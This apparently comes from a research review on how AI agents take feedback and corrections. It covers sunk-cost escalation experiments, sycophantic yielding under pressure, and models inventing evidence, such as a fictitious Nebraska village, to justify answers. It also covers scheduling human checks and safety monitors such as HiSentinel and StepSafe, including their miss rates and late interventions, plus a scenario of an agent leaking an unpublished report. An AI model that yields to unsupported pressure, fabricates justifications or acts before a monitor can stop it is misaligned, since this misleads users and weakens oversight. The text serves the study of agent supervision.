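Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted a classic experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini. The model invests $10 million in one of a company's two divisions, learns how that division performed over the next five years, and then divides another $20 million between the two. After bad results, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million if it had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. This difference is small and runs opposite to the original experiment, in which people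 invested the most when they were personally responsible for the bad choice.

Escalation did appear in two other settings. In the first, two copies of the model discussed the second investment over three rounds of messages. They escalated in 46.2% of runs when one was in charge and the other advised it, and in 99.2% when they were equals. In the second, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, was going through a divorce and had a child's university fees to pay. It gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

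Neither result is strong. In the group experiment, the published numbers are inconsistent. The average share of money for one division is 48.7% over all runs, but the averages for the two groups are 46.2% and 99.2%, which would combine to about 73%. The paper also gives about 68 as the number of escalations expected by chance in each group, but its totals imply about 182. The expected number of runs *without* escalation is about 68, so the two outcomes may be mislabeled somewhere.

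The executive experiment has no comparison group without the personal pressures. The executive's stock options also depended on the failing division, which gave the executive a selfish reason to fund it regardless of earlier spending.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found no sunk-cost effect in GPT-OSS-120B. The model decided whether to continue a project after reading a prompt that either mentioned earlier investment or didn't. Bose tried 12 versions of the prompt, varying whether it named the experiment, whether the story was familiar or invented, and what personality the model should adopt. Mentioning the investment made no difference in nine versions and a difference of at most 1.9 percentage points in the others. In people, the effect is about 35 points. However, Bose told the model outright that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective,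 and an agent halfway through a task is rarely told this so clearly.

In both studies, a model did not escalate in the simplest case, where it decided alone. Escalation appeared only with group discussion or an elaborate role. There is therefore little reason to think an agent working alone rejects late corrections because of the effort it has spent. But the investment in these experiments was only a few sentences about money, and nobody has yet run the same comparison with dozens of the agent's own tool calls as the investment.

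### Giving way to pressure

An agent that changes its work after a complaint may be responding to new information or only to the complaint. The second is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure the two responses separately:

- **Unsupported yielding:** the model's first answer is right. The user suggests a wrong one and asks, "Are you sure?" The score is the share of right answers the model gives up for a wrong one.
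- **Rational updating:** the model's first answer is wrong. The next message contains facts that support the right one. The score is the share of wrong answers the model corrects.

They tested four small open models on common misconceptions, little-known facts, fact-checking and algebra. These are the averages before any special training:

| Model | Yields to pressure | Updates from a reference note | Updates when the user states the same facts |
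|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong answers when given evidence. All four models also updated their answers less when the user presented the same facts as an opinion. Someone who tells an agent that the fiscal year starts in February may therefore do better to attach the page that shows this.

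#### Training models to resist pressure

The obvious remedy is to train models to hold their ground. Ma and colleagues did this with pairs of preferred and rejected replies, training the model to make the preferred reply more likely. One set of pairs taught it to keep a right answer under pressure, and another taught it to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, with updating measured using the reference note.

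| Test | Pressure pairs only: yielding | Pressure pairs only: updating | Both sets: yielding | Both sets: updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Little-known facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Algebra | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

After training on pressure alone, the model was much harder to talk out of a right answer on all four tests. In fact-checking, it also became far less likely to accept evidence. An agent trained this way might score well on a test of sycophancy and then ignore a valid correction to a report.

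The trade-off was common but not universal. Across the four models, pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test. In nine of those 12, at least one of the two measures of updating got worse, sometimes only slightly. Training on both sets helped, but yielding and updating still did not both improve in seven of the 16 combinations. Qwen3-8B, which seldom yielded to begin with, yielded more after training on pressure alone.

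The two behaviors may be linked partly because they depend on many of the same neurons. Ma and colleagues identified the 50 neurons that most influenced each behavior on the misconceptions test. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of them were the same for both. Some overlap is expected, because both behaviors involve choosing between a right and a wrong answer after a new message. Still, the overlap fits the finding that changing one behavior often changes the other.

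#### Going along without being persuaded

A model can also give in to others after stating the right answer itself. Bose repeated, with language models, a famous conformity experiment in which a person matches the lengths of lines after several others have all given the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented this as an ordinary task, but it did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment. In some of those trials, it stated the correct answer before giving the group's answer instead. Two Llama models almost never conformed with either prompt.

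GPT-OSS-120B may have inferred from the name how a participant is supposed to behave. Tests of whether a model gives way can therefore partly measure whether it recognizes the test. In real work, too, an agent's agreement is weak evidence that the user has persuaded it, so a user who isn't sure about a complaint should ask what the agent found when it checked.

### When one reason for an answer falls away

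Some feedback removes a reason for a conclusion without contradicting the conclusion itself. Suppose an agent used fiscal quarters because someone requested them in an email, and the company's settings file also specifies them. The user then writes, "Ignore that email, it was meant for someone else." The agent should keep the fiscal quarters, because the settings file still supports them.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models on cases like this. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so B is the right choice at first. The user then withdraws B's priority. The model should keep B if B also has the highest score, and otherwise switch to the candidate who does.

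All ten models solved the first part perfectly. The table shows their average accuracy after the withdrawal, both when they answered immediately and when they first wrote a brief reason.

| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with a brief reason | Should change, with a brief reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| Tracking a changing situation (bAbI) | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
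| Logic in everyday language (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| Logic with explicit rules (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

In three of the four tasks, the models did worse when the answer should have stayed the same. They often treated the loss of one reason as a rejection of the whole answer. Some of their written explanations show a more specific mistake. After a candidate lost priority, the model left it out altogether and compared only the other candidates' scores.

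When models answered the bAbI task immediately, they instead more often failed to make a necessary change, much like the web agents that reported travel times from a route the user had since corrected. So whether models keep too much or too little depends on the task. The lower figures for the two logic tasks also include many questions that the models had answered wrongly before the user withdrew anything.

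The models' earlier answer does not seem to have mattered much here. When Park and colleagues blocked the last position of the prompt from drawing on that answer, accuracy in choosing a candidate changed by about one point. The block covered only that position, so the earlier answer could still have influenced the choice indirectly.

Instructions to review the remaining evidence helped a little, raising accuracy by an average of 3.2 points when the answer should have stayed the same. Writing a brief reason first helped more, and so did training on similar examples, although the benefit of training carried over poorly to other tasks. A user can also avoid the problem by saying what still holds, for example, "Ignore the email, but keep the fiscal quarters."

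### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An agent that cites accounting conventions to defend its table may be keeping the table for another reason, or for no reason. Rationalization is therefore hard to prove, because the experimenter has to know whether the stated reasons influenced the decision.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares the reasons models gave for opposite answers. Eight models answered 200 factual questions and also saw a document with a wrong answer. One prompt presented the document as a new source, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the document's answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

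The reasons given for opposite answers were nearly as similar in meaning (a score of 0.784) as the reasons given for matching ones (0.817). For unrelated questions, the score was 0.14. In one case, a document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in two replies that Seki was an amateur astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim in one reply and rejected it in the other.

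The result shows mainly that most of a model's explanation can be background that would support either decision. It does not prove that the reasons were false, because two texts about the same astronomer will look alike whatever their conclusions, and the sentences that mattered did differ. Claude suggested in one text that another person might have the same name, and wrote in the other that the claim did not fit what it knew.

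Invented evidence is a clearer sign of rationalization. When asked about a place called The Hague, Llama 4 Maverick accepted a document's claim that the place was in Douglas County and wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. No such village exists. An automatic check flagged 15.2% of the answers Llama accepted from documents for claiming independent knowledge of this kind, and between 3.6% and 6.2% for the other models. About 40% of the flags were false alarms. In these cases the models were justifying answers they had just taken from a document, so agents can rationalize when they give way, as well as when they refuse to.

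Stated confidence was slightly more informative than the arguments. On obscure facts, models with lower confidence were more likely to follow the wrong document. But confidence was only weakly linked to actual knowledge, accounting for about 2% of the variation, and the link may not hold elsewhere. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) had six models match three short handwritten texts to the ages of their writers. Confidence rose with accuracy for only one model, Claude Fable 5, and fell as accuracy rose for three others.

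#### Admitting a mistake

After most of these matching tasks, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the models to explain their choices. The models blamed the text or the setup, or stood by their original reasoning, in only 4 of 603 explanations. This is some evidence against a general habit of defending errors, though Lee presented the correct ages as settled fact, so the models had little room to defend their answers.

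DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model and also the least accurate. It mentioned stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, but in the basic version of the task it was right only 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%. The experiment used only three texts. Because every session started afresh, it also could not show whether admitting a mistake changes what a model does next. The solvers in *FEEDBACK FRICTION* got to try again, and they repeated some errors even after saying they understood the correction.

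These experiments make it plausible that agents rationalize, but they don't demonstrate it. Kumaran and colleagues show that a model can favor an answer because it is its own, but their models gave no reasons. Jeripity Venkata examined reasons, but not those given to defend faulty work against a correct critique. A more direct test would give many copies of an agent the same faulty table and the same correct critique, telling half that they had made the table and half that a colleague had. If the agents defended the table only when they believed it was theirs, using arguments that applied equally well to a colleague's, it would be hard to explain their behavior as anything but rationalization.

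## How to choose the moment for a check or an intervention

A person or a monitoring system can check an agent at points planned in advance, or step in when something looks wrong. Planned checks save time mainly when the agent goes wrong early. Monitors that examine every action before it runs can prevent wasted work and harm, but they also interrupt runs that are going well, and they must step in before an action that can't be undone. People cannot give every action their full attention. Experienced users of one coding agent approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often.

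### Checks at planned points

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking a hotel and editing an image. When a result was wrong, participants usually went through the same cycle:

1. **Confirm:** compare the result with the request.
2. **Diagnose:** go through the steps from the beginning to find the first wrong one.
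3. **Correct:** tell the agent what to fix.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step on.

An extra check partway through a task shortens diagnosis and redoing, because any error must lie in the steps since the last check. The check also takes time, which is wasted if the work is sound. Zhou and colleagues calculate the schedule with the lowest expected total time, using the probability that the agent gets each step right and the times for confirming, diagnosing and redoing.

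Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and will check next after step $j$. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time still to come is

$$T_{i,j} = c + P_{i,j}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{i,m}\bigl[(m-i)\,d + (j-m+1)\,r + V_{m-1}\bigr].$$

Here $c$ is the time for one confirmation, $d$ the time to diagnose one step and $r$ the time to redo one. $P_{i,j}$ is the probability that all the steps up to $j$ are right, and $Q_{i,m}$ the probability that the first error is at step $m$. $V_i$ is the smallest $T_{i,j}$ over all choices of $j$. The last step always gets a check, so the calculation starts there and works backwards. The calculation leaves out the time to explain a correction, because the user has to explain every error under any schedule.

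#### An example with four stages

Suppose the quarterly report has four stages: fetching the transactions, grouping them, calculating growth rates and drawing charts. The agent gets each stage right 90% of the time. A check takes 30 seconds, diagnosis takes 20 seconds per stage and redoing the work takes two minutes per stage.

The user spends 30 seconds checking the end of a single stage. One time in ten, the user finds an error, which adds 20 seconds to diagnose it, 120 seconds to redo the stage and another round of checking. The expected time per stage is therefore $V = 30 + 0.1(140 + V)$, or about 49 seconds, and four such stages take 196 seconds. The same method gives the other totals, which exclude the agent's first attempt at each stage.

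| When the user checks | 90% accuracy per stage | 99% accuracy per stage |
|---|---|---|
| After every stage | 196 seconds | 127 seconds |
| After stages 2 and 4 | 166 seconds | 70 seconds |
| After stage 4 only | 197 seconds | 45 seconds |

At 90% accuracy, checking after every stage is about as slow as checking only at the end, and one check in the middle is faster than both. At 99%, the middle check saves less time than the 30 seconds it takes. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a 16-step task. Checking nearly every step worked best when accuracy per step was 70% or lower, and checking only the last step worked best at 99%. When some steps were less reliable than others, the best schedule concentrated checks around them.

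The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions. When the researchers simulated schedules with checks at random points, the best took only slightly longer than the calculated schedule. A user without good estimates of the inputs could therefore still do well with a rough schedule.

#### The study with 48 people

To test the schedules, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a check only at the end. The average time was 228.9 seconds with the calculated checks and 264.7 seconds without them, a 13.54% reduction, and 39 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks.

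The time saved by intermediate checks depended on when the agent made its error. The checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each confirmation also took 38% less time on average, because participants had fewer steps to consider.

The average saving is probably larger than ordinary use would produce, because every run in this comparison contained an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers used in their model, about a third of the runs should have had no error, and extra checks on those runs only add time. The study also didn't test letting participants interrupt whenever they liked, so it doesn't show that scheduled checks work better than letting a watchful user decide when to step in.

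The model assumes that work is clearly right or wrong and that the user always notices an error, but participants in the first study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The model also counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any step, so it would treat sending an email to the board like any other step.

### A sentinel that reads each action before it runs

Unlike a fixed schedule, a monitor can respond to what the agent is about to do. *Learning When and How to Intervene* gives a reason to judge actions before the agent takes them instead of waiting for visible trouble. It cites a study of 1,184 failed command-line agent runs. Half had made their decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. Monitors that read the runs as they unfolded caught at most 8.7% of the failures before recovery became impossible.

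The paper's own monitor, HiSentinel, is a small model that reads the task, the earlier steps and the agent's next action. It allows the action, redirects the agent or pauses the run to ask a person. When it redirects the agent, the harness withholds the action and the agent proposes another.

#### Learning from hindsight

Whether an action was a mistake is often clear only from what happened next, which the sentinel can't see. The researchers therefore used recorded runs to train it:

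1. GPT-5.5 read individual decisions together with their consequences. It judged whether stepping in would have made success more likely than letting the agent continue. If the agent was already recovering from a clumsy action, the right label was "allow". Human reviewers rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed.
2. A larger model, the teacher, learned to predict from the decision and its recorded consequences whether to intervene.
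3. The sentinel learned from the labels and from the teacher's probabilities, without seeing the consequences. It used the teacher's probabilities only where knowledge of the outcome had made the teacher more confident in the correct label.

A separate part of the model learned to write the feedback. Most examples of pauses came from questions that coding agents had asked real users.

The hindsight labels are still judgments, because each recording contains only what happened without an intervention and can't show whether one would have worked. Caddie, the critic that Polezhaev and colleagues trained, avoids this problem by learning from runs that continue after its advice, but generating those runs takes far more computation.

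#### Results with coding agents

The table shows success rates with the larger of two sentinels, on 50 software problems and on 100 problems with important details removed.

| Agent | Software problems: alone → with sentinel | Missing details: alone → with sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 30% → 44% | 23% → 33% |
| Devstral | 20% → 30% | 19% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% → 66% | 58% → 61% |

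In one of these problems, the agent had to stop the documentation tool Sphinx from issuing a false warning. It proposed an edit with an empty branch, which would have let the warning through. The sentinel blocked the edit and pointed out the problem. The agent then moved its check ahead of the warning, and its solution passed all the tests.

On the 50 software problems, the sentinel intervened 242 times in Qwen3-Coder's runs. In a review that ignored the final results, 45% of these interventions were rated helpful, 44% neutral and 11% harmful. They rescued eight runs and spoiled one. By the rule for recovery and disruption, interventions that rescue and spoil runs at these rates would help any agent that fails more than about 23% of its tasks. An untrained model of the same size that gave feedback every five steps intervened 284 times, rescued one run and spoiled six.

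The size of the gain is uncertain. In another test, the sentinel reused stored calculations from earlier steps, which should have changed its decisions only through rounding. Qwen3-Coder then solved 18 problems instead of 22. The paper gives this as a reason not to reuse calculations, but the drop also suggests that two nearly identical sentinels can lead to results that differ by more than half the measured gain. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gain was three problems in each set, which could easily be due to chance.

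### Predicting the result from the first steps

If the first steps of a run can predict its outcome, a harness could abandon bad attempts early. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Before the Rollout Ends* by having a coding agent start several attempts at the same problem and stop each one after a set number of steps. A judge model compared the attempts, consulted notes on similar problems and wrote a list of weighted criteria, such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug before editing. The judge scored each attempt against this list, and the agent continued from the highest-scoring ones.

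The table shows how often the attempt finally chosen solved the problem, with eight attempts per problem and two different agents.

| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| After 20 steps | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| After 40 steps | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| After 60 steps | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| After 80 steps | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| By the best rival judge, from finished attempts | 63.4% | 69.4% |
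| By a perfect judge, from finished attempts | 76.2% | 78.6% |

After 20 steps, the method had achieved about a third of the possible improvement over a random choice. For Nemotron, it used 15% as many tokens as the best rival. After 60 steps, it achieved about half. Later steps added little, perhaps because the agents rarely changed their diagnosis of a bug. Yao and colleagues noticed that an agent might recover from a fruitless search by opening more files, but seldom gave up a wrong diagnosis.

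The judge only has to rank attempts at the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty, so these results don't mean that it can predict whether a particular run will fail. Even its rankings were often wrong in separate training runs with a smaller agent, where its scores after 40 steps agreed with the final tests for only 60.9% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

A signal this weak can still help choose which of eight attempts to drop, since the others continue. It is a poor reason to interrupt when there is only one attempt, because a false alarm could spoil work that would have succeeded.

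### Deadlines set by irreversible actions

When an agent could do lasting harm, the monitor has to consider how long an intervention can still prevent it. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, train a safety monitor on recorded runs with three marked steps:

- The **signal** is the first step at which the danger is visible.
- The **boundary** is the step that breaks a rule.
- The **last preventable step** is the last one at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

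Suppose the agent reads a message at step 34 asking it to share the unpublished quarterly report with an outside consultant. At step 36, it breaks company rules by creating a public link to the report. At step 38, it emails the link to the consultant. The signal is step 34, the boundary is step 36 and the last preventable step is step 38. Deleting the link at step 37 would prevent the leak, but by step 39 the consultant may have read the report.

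Before each action, the monitor can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. In training, the monitor's score depends on the stage of the run.

| Stage | In the example | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | Steps 1–33 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal to just before the boundary | Steps 34–35 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary | Step 36 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
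| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | Step 37 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | Step 38 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Asking a question makes sense at step 34 because the consultant might have permission to see the report, but by step 38 only stopping earns a reward. If the boundary is also the last preventable step, such as when a single command deletes a database, the scores in the last row apply.

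Training compares several responses to the same step, so a later mistake doesn't lower the score of an earlier correct decision. Steps that need an intervention also get as much total weight as the far more common safe ones. To reduce false alarms, the monitor writes rules that explain why certain suspicious actions are harmless. Training keeps a rule only if it clears at least half of a sample of similar false alarms and doesn't excuse any of the real violations used to test it.

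#### Catching harm without stopping sound work

Gu and colleagues tested monitors on 4,033 recorded runs. They measured how many unsafe runs each monitor failed to stop in time, and how many safe runs it left alone.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% |
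| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |

ShieldAgent misses very little because it flags most runs, including safe ones. The two StepSafe models strike a better balance than the other small monitors, but GPT-5.6 Sol outperforms them on both measures without special training. A small monitor may still be the practical choice for reading every action because it costs less to run.

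False alarms matter more in long runs because each step adds another chance of one. The smaller StepSafe model raises no false alarm in 80% of safe runs. If runs were four times as long, with the same independent risk of a false alarm at each step, that share would fall to $0.8^4$, or 41%.

#### Acting in time

For unsafe runs, the first intervention by the smaller StepSafe model came at these times:

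| First intervention | Share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|
| Two or more actions before the last preventable step | 19.5% |
| One action before it | 29.4% |
| At the last preventable step | 29.7% |
| Too late or never | 21.3% |

Gu and colleagues count the two middle rows as timely and the first as early. This doesn't quite match the training, which rewards a question as soon as the danger is visible, even if the last preventable step is still several actions away.

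The monitor's decisions only help if the harness waits for them. If a stop took effect two actions late, the interventions in the two middle rows, 59.1% of the total, would not prevent the harm. A slower system would have to raise the alarm earlier, when the evidence is weaker, or hold back dangerous actions until it decides. StepSafe judges each action before it runs, but the test used recordings, so it doesn't show how a live agent would respond to being stopped.

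### Helpers that step in too soon

A monitor that can intervene at any time may do so too soon. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) had four models act as teachers while a small student model solved 1,500 mathematics problems, programming problems and brain teasers. Each teacher saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send a single message.

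The teachers intervened on 90% of the problems, on average only 18% of the way through the student's reasoning. Many of these interventions were unnecessary. GPT-5.2 stepped in on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone, and GPT-OSS-120B on all of them. Telling the teachers to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

Overall, the messages still helped, turning a wrong answer into a right one in 25.5% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 5.4%. But the teachers did better when they saw the full reasoning and whether the answer was right. They then intervened on 54% of problems, typically just past the middle of the attempt. They almost never interrupted a successful attempt, and they turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 1.2% of cases. Their early interventions therefore seem to come largely from uncertainty about whether the student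 would recover.

Teo and colleagues also asked 50 people to act as teachers on 30 of the brain teasers. Half of them saw the reasoning piece by piece, as the models did.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an intervention | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of intervention | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
| Interventions on problems the student would have solved | 37% | 72% |
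| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

The third row is based on only six brain teasers, and people sometimes used their message to praise the student. The comparison also concerns teaching, where a learner may benefit from struggling. Someone who only wants an agent to finish a report has no reason to mind if a message gives away the answer.

The tendency to speak early matters more for agents. A person who waits until three quarters of the run is over may be too late to prevent an irreversible action, while a model that interrupts after a few steps may disturb a sound plan. A monitor could reduce both problems by blocking dangerous actions immediately and giving general advice only when the evidence is strong.

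### How people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, users approve each action, but they can let the agent run without asking for approval. New users do this in about 20% of sessions, while people who have completed 750 sessions do it in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users correct the agent when it asks for approval, while experienced users let it work and step in when necessary. The figures fit this explanation, but they don't prove that individuals change with practice, because people who use Claude Code hundreds of times may have supervised it differently from the start.

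Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Most interruptions therefore resemble clarification or critique more than the changes of mind that InterruptBench simulates. Claude sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

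Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. The most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35%). These stops reduce how much the user has to watch, although the data don't show whether the agent asks at the right moments.

People also differ in how closely they want to be involved. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* draws on hundreds of recorded sessions in which people and agents took turns acting on websites. It distinguishes hands-off, hands-on, collaborative and takeover styles, and uses them to build agents that predict when a particular person will step in. A hands-on user might welcome a check that a hands-off user would dismiss without reading. But an agent that follows people's habits could still pause at the wrong time, because people may not step in when the work most needs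 it.

### Attention and delay

Frequent requests can turn approval into a habit, as with the developer who learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter". A calculated schedule can't account for this if it assumes users catch every error. If people pay less attention with each request, the best number of checks is lower than the calculated one.

Most requests for approval concern reversible actions. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls as irreversible. The calls came from agents that companies and developers had built on its models. At that rate, a person who approves every action would approve about 124 reversible actions for each irreversible one. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. If the harness can identify high-stakes actions reliably, users could focus on those and review the rest at a few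 planned points.

Users can also become less careful when an agent succeeds often, and an agent that is right 99% of the time gives them little practice at finding errors. Zhou and colleagues therefore think that once agents become reliable, checks also serve to keep users' trust in line with the agents' actual performance. They recommend estimating accuracy from real use, since an agent may do better on benchmarks than on a user's own tasks. One method is to update the estimate after every check. For example, nine successes and one failure give an estimate of 90%, and one more failure lowers it to 82%.

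Even an attentive user may respond too late. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so someone who looks away for a minute may return to find the work finished. At the other extreme, about one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes in early 2026, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

If the harness holds an action until the user responds, a slow answer delays the task and leaves the agent idle but does no other harm. For the quarterly report, the harness could prompt the user about the fiscal calendar while they are still at the desk, let the agent work through the table and charts, and hold the email to the board until the user comes back.

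## How the timing of feedback in training changes what agents learn

When training rewards only the final result, useful and useless actions in the same run can get similar credit. Feedback on individual steps can distinguish them, and in some experiments it has produced much better agents. Agents can also learn when to ask for feedback, although the gains so far are smaller. Interrupting an agent during training can teach it to avoid interruptions, depending on the training method.

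### Rewarding the result or the steps

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward depends only on the final result under outcome supervision, while process supervision gives each step its own reward. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a run should get credit for the reward.

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions to write the quarterly report and earns a reward of 1 if the report is right. Many methods credit each action with the rewards that follow it, and count distant rewards for less:

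$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount per step. At action 5, the agent looks up the fiscal calendar, which determines whether the report will be right. At action 30, it opens the same file again for no reason. If the report is right and $\gamma = 0.95$, action 30 gets a credit of 0.60, while action 5 gets only 0.17. If the report is wrong, all 40 actions get zero, including the ones that fetched the right transactions.

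Feedback on the final outcome can still show which actions are useful, but only over many runs. If looking up the calendar raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires roughly 390 runs with the lookup and 390 without it. A judge who can recognize a good step could identify the lookup as useful after seeing it once.

Early comparisons of the two kinds of supervision used math problems. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that models trained with feedback only on final answers got about as many school-level word problems right as models trained with feedback on each step, and needed less labeling. To get the reasoning right as well, the models needed feedback on their steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to harder problems.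 The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of the test problems, more than the one trained on final answers.

People had to label those steps by hand, which is expensive. An agent's steps can also be harder to judge than lines of algebra, because a search may look pointless until its result matters 20 actions later.

### Step-level credit from the environment

An agent's environment often shows immediately whether an action worked. Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use these replies in place of human labels. Their method, EFCA, scores each action in two ways:

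- **Immediate feedback:** +1 if the reply reports progress, such as "You pick up ...", −1 if it reports a failure, such as "Nothing happens", and 0 otherwise.
- **Recent history:** −1 if all of the last few actions failed, a smaller penalty if none of them made progress, and 0 otherwise.

EFCA then multiplies the action's ordinary credit by a weight:

$$w_t = 1 + \lambda\,(\alpha\, c_t^{\text{now}} + \beta\, c_t^{\text{recent}})$$

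The scores are $c_t^{\text{now}}$ and $c_t^{\text{recent}}$. Fixed limits keep the weight within a set range. With the settings that scored best in tests ($\lambda = 0.4$, $\alpha = 1.5$, $\beta = 0.8$), an action that makes progress has a weight of 1.6 and a failed action 0.4. A failed action at the end of a series of failures has a weight of 0.08 before the limits apply.

This mainly helps to sort the actions within successful runs. If a failed run earns no reward, its actions get zero credit, so multiplying by 1.6 still leaves the useful ones unrewarded.

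The table compares success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. GRPO, a common training method, gives every action in a run the same credit. GiGPO and GraphGPO credit steps separately, but they calculate that credit from final results, for example by comparing steps that different runs took in similar situations.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B model | ALFWorld, 7B model | WebShop, 1.5B model | WebShop, 7B model |
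|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 83.3% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 90.9% | 94.3% | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| GraphGPO | 92.7% | 95.3% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
| EFCA | 95.3% | 96.0% | 75.9% | 78.9% |

Most of the improvement on ALFWorld comes from giving steps separate credit. Using the environment's replies adds at most a few points more, and GraphGPO succeeds more often than EFCA on WebShop. EFCA's small lead on ALFWorld may also be partly due to tuning. When Huo and colleagues varied only $\beta$, the smaller model's ALFWorld score ranged from 89.9% to 95.3%. They also took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper instead of running every method under the same conditions.

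EFCA would also give extra weight to a mistake that the environment reports as a success, such as saving a table with the wrong quarters.

### Feedback after one step or many

A learner that updates after every step can correct mistakes quickly, but it can't see their later consequences. *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off on eight Atari games. A language model wrote a program to play each game and revised it in response to feedback. In one condition, it revised the program after seeing a single action and its immediate reward, and in the other, after seeing a longer stretch of play. The experimenters ran five trials per game and tested the finished programs on longer games.

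Longer feedback worked better in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Asterix, while one-step feedback worked better in Freeway, Enduro, Q*bert and Seaquest. Nie and colleagues suggest that longer feedback helps in Space Invaders because a shot scores only later, while frequent revisions help in Freeway. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and with five trials per game some of the differences may be chance. We would also expect an even split if neither condition had a real advantage.

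The experiment changed a program's text rather than a model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about training agents. It does suggest that developers should test feedback length on their own task instead of assuming that longer feedback is better.

### Training an agent to ask for feedback

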